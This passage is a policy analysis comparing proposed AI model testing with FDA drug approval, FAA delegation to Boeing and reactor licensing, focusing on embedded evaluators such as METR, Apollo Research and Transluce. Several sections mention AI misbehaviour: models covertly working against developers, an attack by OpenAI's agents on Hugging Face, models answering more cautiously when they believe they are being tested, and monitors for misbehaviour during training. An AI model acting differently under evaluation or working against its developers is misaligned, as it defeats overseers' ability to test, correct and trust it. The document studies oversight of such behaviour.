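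Delay is also especially harmful in cybersecurity. A model that can find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and the June order encourages its use to protect banks and hospitals. If attackers already have a comparable model from elsewhere, every week of testing leaves defenders worse off. Trump's concern about China is a version of this argument. However, an American developer could still train its next model while waiting to release the current one, so the wait should do little to reduce the country's lead in research. A wait that covered internal use could reduce it more, because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones.

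A 30-day test would still be a much smaller burden than drug approval was. Thirty days is about a twentieth of the 20 months that drug approval took in the 1970s. Patients with no existing treatment had to wait for the FDA's decision, while people waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one, so they go without only the improvement, and only for a month if no queue forms. The 1962 law also required long and expensive trials, which may have discouraged firms from developing drugs. Lending the government a finished model would cost a developer far less.

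Supporters of a compulsory test argue that developers are most likely to skip a voluntary one when it is most needed, because a developer that is behind its competitors, or suspects that its model will do badly, has the most reason to avoid it. ARI and its allies wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow." A hacking model mostly harms people who have no connection to its developer, and the developer might be unable to pay for all the damage, which is one of the classic reasons for regulating in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that it has released for anyone to download.

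Waiting can also reduce harm. If trusted partners such as hospitals and banks can use a new model for a few weeks before criminals get it, they can repair flaws that it finds in their systems. The benefit comes from this head start, whose length the June order leaves open, and it is larger if the partners have enough engineers to make the repairs. Waiting seldom reduced harm in this way with drugs, because a drug did not become safer while its application was in the FDA's queue.

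The case for requiring a test is therefore stronger than the case for requiring a fixed wait. If the testers finish in ten days and no partner needs more time for repairs, the other 20 days of a 30-day wait add little. The drug lag is a good reason to limit the time and to fund enough testers before the law takes effect. It is a weaker reason to reject testing, because much of the FDA's delay came from applications that sat unread, and the agency later became much faster while keeping its power to refuse approval.

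## Outside and in-house evaluators of AI companies

The FAA had too few engineers, so it let Boeing employees make findings on its behalf. The US government probably has too few specialists to examine every frontier AI model closely, so developers' own staff and outside evaluators invited by the developers do much of the checking. Unlike the Boeing employees, these evaluators have no authority from the government.

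### In-house teams and hired auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI both employ people who test their models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI has also let outside groups test early versions since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes these tests as a supplement to the company's own.

In late September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies set their own safety controls and open them to internal and independent outside review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). In December, the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal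 safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its technical controls.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with them. The standards are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

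The two best-known state laws don't fill this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

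In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data.

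METR had been working at Anthropic since August and published its first results on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

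METR's review took roughly 1,100 hours of work. NRC staff spent about a hundred times as many hours on the first phase of reviewing NuScale's reactor. METR was answering one question rather than checking a whole design, but its review was still small for a company whose products change so quickly.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

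### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
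| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success | One training run at first, with a separate study of monitoring to follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A six-week pilot from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

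In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but considers the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is narrower, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it "is not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

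### Advice and legal findings

When a unit member at Boeing finds that a part meets a rule, the finding legally counts as the FAA's own. Boeing cannot get a type certificate without these findings, so a unit member who refuses to make one can hold up approval until Boeing fixes the problem or the FAA decides otherwise.

An AI company's evaluators only give advice. If METR concluded that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could still release it, because no law requires the company to get approval first. If METR concluded that the model was safe, that would not count as government approval.

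But METR can disagree with the company in public, which a unit member normally can't do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The table compares Boeing's ODA unit with the two AI arrangements whose terms are best known.

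| | Unit member at Boeing | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person |
| Who pays | Boeing | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's equipment and models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| To whom the checker reports | Boeing's ODA unit, which acts for the FAA | Anthropic and the public | OpenAI, a safety committee of its foundation's board, and the public |
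| What the checker may see | Design data and tests for the assigned work | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Who can overrule the checker | The FAA | Anthropic can ignore the advice | OpenAI can ignore the advice |
| Who may publish | Findings are normally confidential | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and only about released models |
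| What expertise the government keeps | FAA engineers who supervise the unit | None within the arrangement | None within the arrangement |

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

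The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord will probably be advisers too. The timetable doesn't settle what they may see or publish, or whether the government will receive their reports.

### Hearing about changes in time

The FAA's certification engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016. AI developers change their models much more often, so an evaluator who sees only one version can easily miss an important change.

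The best argument for putting evaluators inside companies is that testing a nearly finished model shortly before release, as outside groups used to do, can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them.

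METR's first assessment at OpenAI should help show whether such access makes a difference. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will sample versions of a model saved during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, along with records from the systems that monitor it for misbehavior. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Finding serious ones would be good evidence for examining models during training.

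OpenAI's agreements still give the company much discretion. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree. The published terms also don't require OpenAI to tell Transluce when a model or its safeguards change after the assessment.

Conversations with employees are also restricted. NPR reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with anyone who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. At Boeing, unit members usually dealt with the FAA through company managers, and the 2016 warning about MCAS never reached the agency. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, but this is less useful when an employee has a concern that nobody else has noticed, because assessors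 need to know whom to ask.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Investigators learned much of what they know about MCAS from Boeing's emails and minutes, so this restriction could matter a great deal.

Even an evaluator with full access doesn't solve the FAA's original problem, because none of these agreements requires anyone to tell the government about a dangerous change. It is also unclear what an evaluator would do after finding an urgent danger in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce could tell the board's committee but could not publish its results on that model.

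### Protection from managers

The company that outside evaluators examine does not decide their salaries or promotions, which gives them a clear advantage over Boeing's unit members. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

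Outside evaluators still depend on developers inviting them back. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer might lose access to its next model, and the developer could choose a more agreeable replacement. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator and a developer seriously disagree about whether to release a model.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is closer than some others. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

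Critics also worry about friendships between auditors and company staff. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff to find it hard to criticize them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." As Gyges points out, METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them.

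METR's willingness to question Anthropic's view of its warning threshold is some evidence against capture, but it is a single case, and METR agreed with the company on the main question of whether the risk was low. Evaluators who stayed outside the company would form fewer friendships with its staff but would also see less. Despite these concerns, Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. A company could reduce the risk of capture by rotating evaluators, as long as each new team had enough time to learn the company's systems.

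In-house safety staff depend on the company for their careers, as unit members do, but they have no legal authority to withhold an approval. California's 2025 law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers, but it may not cover visiting evaluators, who work for someone else. It is not known how often managers press safety staff to change their conclusions. No AI company appears to have published anything like Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members.

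### What the public gets to read

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its broad conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment because they cannot check most of the evidence behind it. This is a serious weakness because much of the redacted material, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

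Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

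Chiodo thinks letting a company reserve any right to redact is a failure from the start. But a developer would be unlikely to show outsiders its most valuable secrets if they could publish everything, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI may redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Edwards doubts that companies will respect that limit, since she expects them to decide what to redact for commercial and political reasons.

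Aviation avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and outside review because the FAA can read Boeing's confidential designs without publishing them. Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator. If METR could send its full report to government specialists who were able to understand it, they could check its reasoning while the public read the shorter version. The government would need to have such specialists on staff.

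### Too few experts on either side

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, or nobody will check that role's work. Such people are scarce and can earn far more by building AI. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI together have 12 people, half the number of engineers in the FAA's Boeing office in 2019.

More money may help. If Anthropic and Accenture each invest $1 billion over five years, that comes to $400 million a year, enough for about 400 evaluators at $1 million each, including computing costs. But the industry may struggle to find that many people, and they would have to learn methods that are still being developed.

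Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits before the science is ready to support them. There are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An aircraft engineer can check a part against a regulation, but an AI evaluator often has to work out what to measure. Models can make that harder. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce found that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and tended to answer more cautiously when they believed it was an employee of an AI company.

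This uncertainty is also a reason to use outside specialists now, since they can try different methods while the government is still hiring. METR published its Anthropic results less than two months after Amodei promised access, while a government testing office would probably take at least several months to recruit people with similar skills, and longer if it could not match industry salaries.

The experience with Boeing shows that when a government relies on such people for too long, its own engineers can lose the practice they need to judge a company's work. The US government may begin with less expertise in AI than the FAA had in aircraft. Its testers at CAISI and the National Security Agency examine models separately, but the secrecy of the June framework makes it impossible to know how many of them could judge a report like METR's. Working alongside the outside teams would give a few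 government specialists practice before Congress asks them to supervise anyone.

### How private checking could grow

Over nine decades, aviation regulators delegated more and more of their work, first to doctors who examined pilots and eventually to manufacturers, which approved most of the certification work on their own aircraft. Each expansion built on an arrangement that already seemed to work.

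The government has no power to approve AI models and so has none to delegate, but officials are considering a larger role for the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let companies establish a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The White House is also considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

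Two of the bills in Congress would use independent verification organizations to test models. These would be separate from the developers, unlike Boeing's ODA unit, and would need government authorization, unlike METR. If developers could choose among these organizations, a strict one would risk losing business to a lenient one. Congress could avoid this problem by having the government assign an organization to each model and pay it from a common fee.

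The evaluators' legal role would matter as much as their funding. If the officials who approved releases under the MONITOR Act lacked the time or expertise to question a private organization's test results, they might approve whatever it recommended, and its advice would then have the effect of an official finding.

So far, outside evaluators' access has not grown steadily. OpenAI offered less in November than Altman had promised in September, although it and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The accord could move faster than delegation did in aviation. If six companies have auditors by the end of December, the next Congress may find it easier to require that arrangement than to create its own testing office.

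## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also examined whether the agency's system would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) concludes that the conditions for such a system may not exist yet, although some could develop. The paper takes no position on whether the FDA's system is the best way to regulate drugs.

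### What approval regulation depends on

Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, the regulator uses the results of required tests to decide whether a firm may take its next step. A rule that lacks either the tests or the power to block that step doesn't qualify. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, required test reports but gave officials no veto.

Drug firms test more than they otherwise would, because regulators usually want more evidence before a launch than the firms do. They also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since much of their future profit depends on drugs they have yet to submit. This incentive might be even stronger in AI, where a new model can replace an old one within months.

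Drug approval also relies on conditions that developed over decades, partly outside the FDA. The product is an identifiable molecule. Companies must register it with the agency before testing it on people, so officials know who is testing what. Scientists know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and how to measure them. Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely.

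AI meets these conditions only in part. A developer or customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to other software. Either step may change what the model can do, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. Evidence is also harder to combine, because an accident involving one version of a model may reveal little about another, whereas thousands of patients who take the same drug provide evidence about one product.

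Uncertainty about harm is a deeper problem. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with AI, people cannot even list all the possible events. They compare red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

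AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks cannot. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it elsewhere. Many companies also build products on models they did not create and may lack the information to test them properly.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to be enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Neither obstacle has to be permanent. The 1906 drug law let the government act only after a product was on sale, and the government gained the power to refuse approval decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration, incident reports and common testing methods. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators who take this approach might be unable to undo the worst harms. Congress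 strengthened drug law after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, but a country may not be able to correct its rules after the worst kind of AI disaster.

### More favorable readings

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, is more favorable to an FDA for AI. It compares foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It finds the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous, and recommends that developers prove their models safe to a regulator before selling them.

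The institute agrees that the risks are unclear and that the ways of measuring them are poor, but it sees this uncertainty as a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an approval system can work well without better measurements. Their argument is stronger here, because a regulator without reliable tests would have to refuse nearly every model or approve many on weak evidence. Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to pay for better tests, but reviewers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

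The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants an AI regulator to have at least as much funding as those in aviation or nuclear power. Britain's aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasizes the information that drug review produces. Companies must give the FDA large numbers of internal documents, which the agency edits for public release. Its staff also do their own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies'. AI developers disclose much less, so compulsory testing could be valuable even if officials rarely rejected a model.

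The AI Now Institute also points out that the FDA checks both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, while AI policy has concentrated on risk. A review that measures only danger, such as the June order's hacking test, cannot show how much the public loses from a delay. But a general-purpose model's benefits are harder to measure, because its developer seldom makes a specific claim that reviewers could check.

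Doctors and insurers can limit the use of a bad drug even after regulators approve it. AI has few equivalent checks, so a dangerous model that passes review is less likely to be stopped afterwards, and reviewers have to catch more of the problems themselves.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug company submits one formulation for review, and every aircraft Boeing builds has to match the approved design. But AI developers change their models so often that test results can be out of date soon after testing ends. Reviewers must then either repeat their work or decide which changes are too small to matter.

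Small changes can add up. The FDA clears some medical devices because they resemble a device already on the market, and the Ada Lovelace Institute describes how successive generations have drifted away from the use the FDA originally approved. The FAA's 13 amendments to the 737's certificate raised a similar problem. Suppose an AI developer could increase the length of the tasks its model can complete by 20 percent without a new review. After ten such updates, the model could complete tasks about six times as long. A regulator could avoid much of this by comparing each update with the last version it fully tested, rather than with the previous version.

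### What a refusal would stop

A drug company needs permission even to test a drug on people, and a utility needs permission to start a reactor, but an AI developer can use a new model internally before anyone outside the company has examined it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, although people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to release a system. METR attributed most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI.

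If the government withheld permission to release a model, the developer would lose sales but could keep using the model to build its successor. Release permits are therefore a weak way to limit AI development to the pace of oversight. Withholding one would slow development somewhat, since sales help pay for computing, but the company's internal models could still move further ahead of the one under review.

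### Measuring danger without causing it

In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to patients and count the injuries. AI testers cannot let a model attack a working hospital to see how many people it hurts, so they measure a proxy for the harm, such as whether the model can break into a practice network. They then have to estimate who would misuse the model and how well the victims could defend themselves.

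Drug and reactor regulators also use indirect evidence. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields the FDA approves most or all new drugs based on stand-in measures such as tumor growth. Reactor regulators relied on calculations and small experiments to judge whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown. But researchers can later compare tumor growth with how long patients live, and engineers know a great deal about how water and metal behave. AI reviewers face a harder problem because nobody has comparable evidence linking a model's test scores to a catastrophe.

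A molecule has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a model may also behave differently when tested, because training might teach it to behave well under test conditions but not in ordinary use. Transluce found that models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, which suggests that this is a practical concern. Testers can disguise tests as ordinary work, study what happens inside the model and read records of its real use, but these methods take time and require more access. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute's researchers interviewed developers and outside testers and concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a product is safe.

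### Recalls and foreign rivals

A developer can switch off a model on its own computers within hours, much faster than a company can recover a drug from pharmacies. But it cannot recall published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require websites that host models to remove harmful ones, which would slow their spread but leave existing copies in use. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

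Rivals abroad also make AI harder to regulate. A foreign drug needs FDA approval to enter the American market, and one that stays out does Americans little harm. A foreign model could help someone attack American computers even if nobody sells it in the United States. If a foreign developer is six months behind and plans to publish its model's weights, holding back an American model protects people from that level of capability for six months at most. Companies could still use those months to repair their systems.

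Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter much more for AI than for drugs. They also show that strict rules do not always lose out to lax ones. European drug regulators once demanded less evidence than the FDA but later moved toward its standards. This is only limited encouragement for AI, because a foreign drug maker that wants American customers has to satisfy the FDA, whereas a state-backed AI laboratory may not need them.

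### Review time and the pace of AI

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The growth during a review is then:

growth = 2^(months of review / 3.6)

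| Months | Review with that limit or goal | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government testing under the June order | 1.2 times |
| 10 | Standard drug review at the FDA | 7 times |
| 18 | Licensing of a new reactor under President Trump's order | 32 times |

Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for 18 months, they would reach about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. An AI regulator that took 18 months to review a model would approve models far behind those developers were using themselves. But if every review took 18 months, public models would still improve as fast as before, only 18 months later.

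The figures do not mean that a model becomes 32 times as dangerous or useful in 18 months. Danger depends on particular skills, and a model could cross an important threshold during a single month of testing. Equal multiples of task length are also not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. But outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple, so this unevenness matters less for today's models.

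The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would mean growth of between 23 and 47 times over 18 months.

The larger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, a much weaker result than finishing half the tasks that take 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that real progress is also much slower than METR's trend implies. Models lag in judgment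 too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

These objections weaken the case for treating 32 as a measure of general progress, but a long review would still be hard to justify unless the testers had found a specific danger. Even if task length took twice as long to double, it would grow by a factor of 2.6 during a ten-month review and nearly six during an 18-month one. It would grow little during a one-month test, provided no queue forms.

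### What makes AI easier to review

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, because officials can get to know them and notice when one breaks the rules. Frontier AI has few developers, and the high cost of training the largest models keeps the number down. Cheaper training methods could raise it, which would make it harder for regulators to find everyone who needed a permit.

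Testers can also repeat an automated test many times within hours by running copies of a model at once, while a drug trial takes years. They can therefore look for much rarer failures. If n independent attempts produce no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For a side effect that never appears in a trial of 3,000 patients, that limit is about one in 1,000. For a model that completes a million runs without a failure, it is about one in 333,000.

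That advantage is smaller than it looks. At three failures per million requests, a model handling ten million requests a day could still fail 30 times a day. The rule also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but attackers deliberately search for unusual requests that make the model fail, whereas patients do not try to provoke side effects.

Not all AI tests are quick, either. METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers also need people to attempt a task to find out how long it takes them, and one attempt at an 860-hour task would occupy an expert for about five months. Some kinds of testing could therefore become slower as models improve and need longer tasks.

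Developers can also widen access to a model in stages, first to a few trusted organizations and then to some of their customers. Drug companies similarly move from small trials to larger ones, but an AI developer can learn from thousands of uses in days. A developer that finds a problem can withdraw the model, as long as it has not published the weights. This makes review easier because officials do not have to settle every question before anyone uses the model.

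However, each stage should depend on results from the last rather than on a promise to study the model later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### A permit before training

A government could require developers to get permission before training a large model, not just before releasing one. Carpenter and Ezell raise this possibility, along with permits for some later modifications and for large data centers. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a milder rule, that developers notify the regulator before large training runs. The regulator could then have a short time to object, as the FDA does before human trials begin.

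A training permit would cover a company's own use of a model as well as its sales, because the company could not create the model without one. Reviewing training runs might also take fewer reviewers than reviewing releases. If five developers each started two large training runs a year, a 90-day review would leave only two or three applications open at a time. If every release needed the same review, 37 would be open at a time at Google's recent pace. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because the companies that supply the computing power can see how much a customer is using.

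The main drawback of granting a permit before training is that reviewers would have no model to test. They could examine the developer's security, its plans for testing during the run and the record of its previous model. Regulators granted the early reactor permits on unfinished designs, which led to costly changes later. The same could happen with an AI permit if reviewers discovered a danger partway through training. Waiting before a run should still cost a developer less than stopping halfway, since it could use its computers for other work while it waited.

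A permit based on computing power would also not cover progress that comes from better methods, smaller experiments and changes after the main training. That is partly why forecasters expected Anthropic's training delay to have so little effect. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on capability growth would cover this progress, but they depend on measuring capability well.

A training permit would work better as a check on security and test plans than as a judgment that a model is safe. Regulators could add tests at set points during training, when developers can still change the model and do not yet rely on it. Regulators would still need to test the finished model before release.
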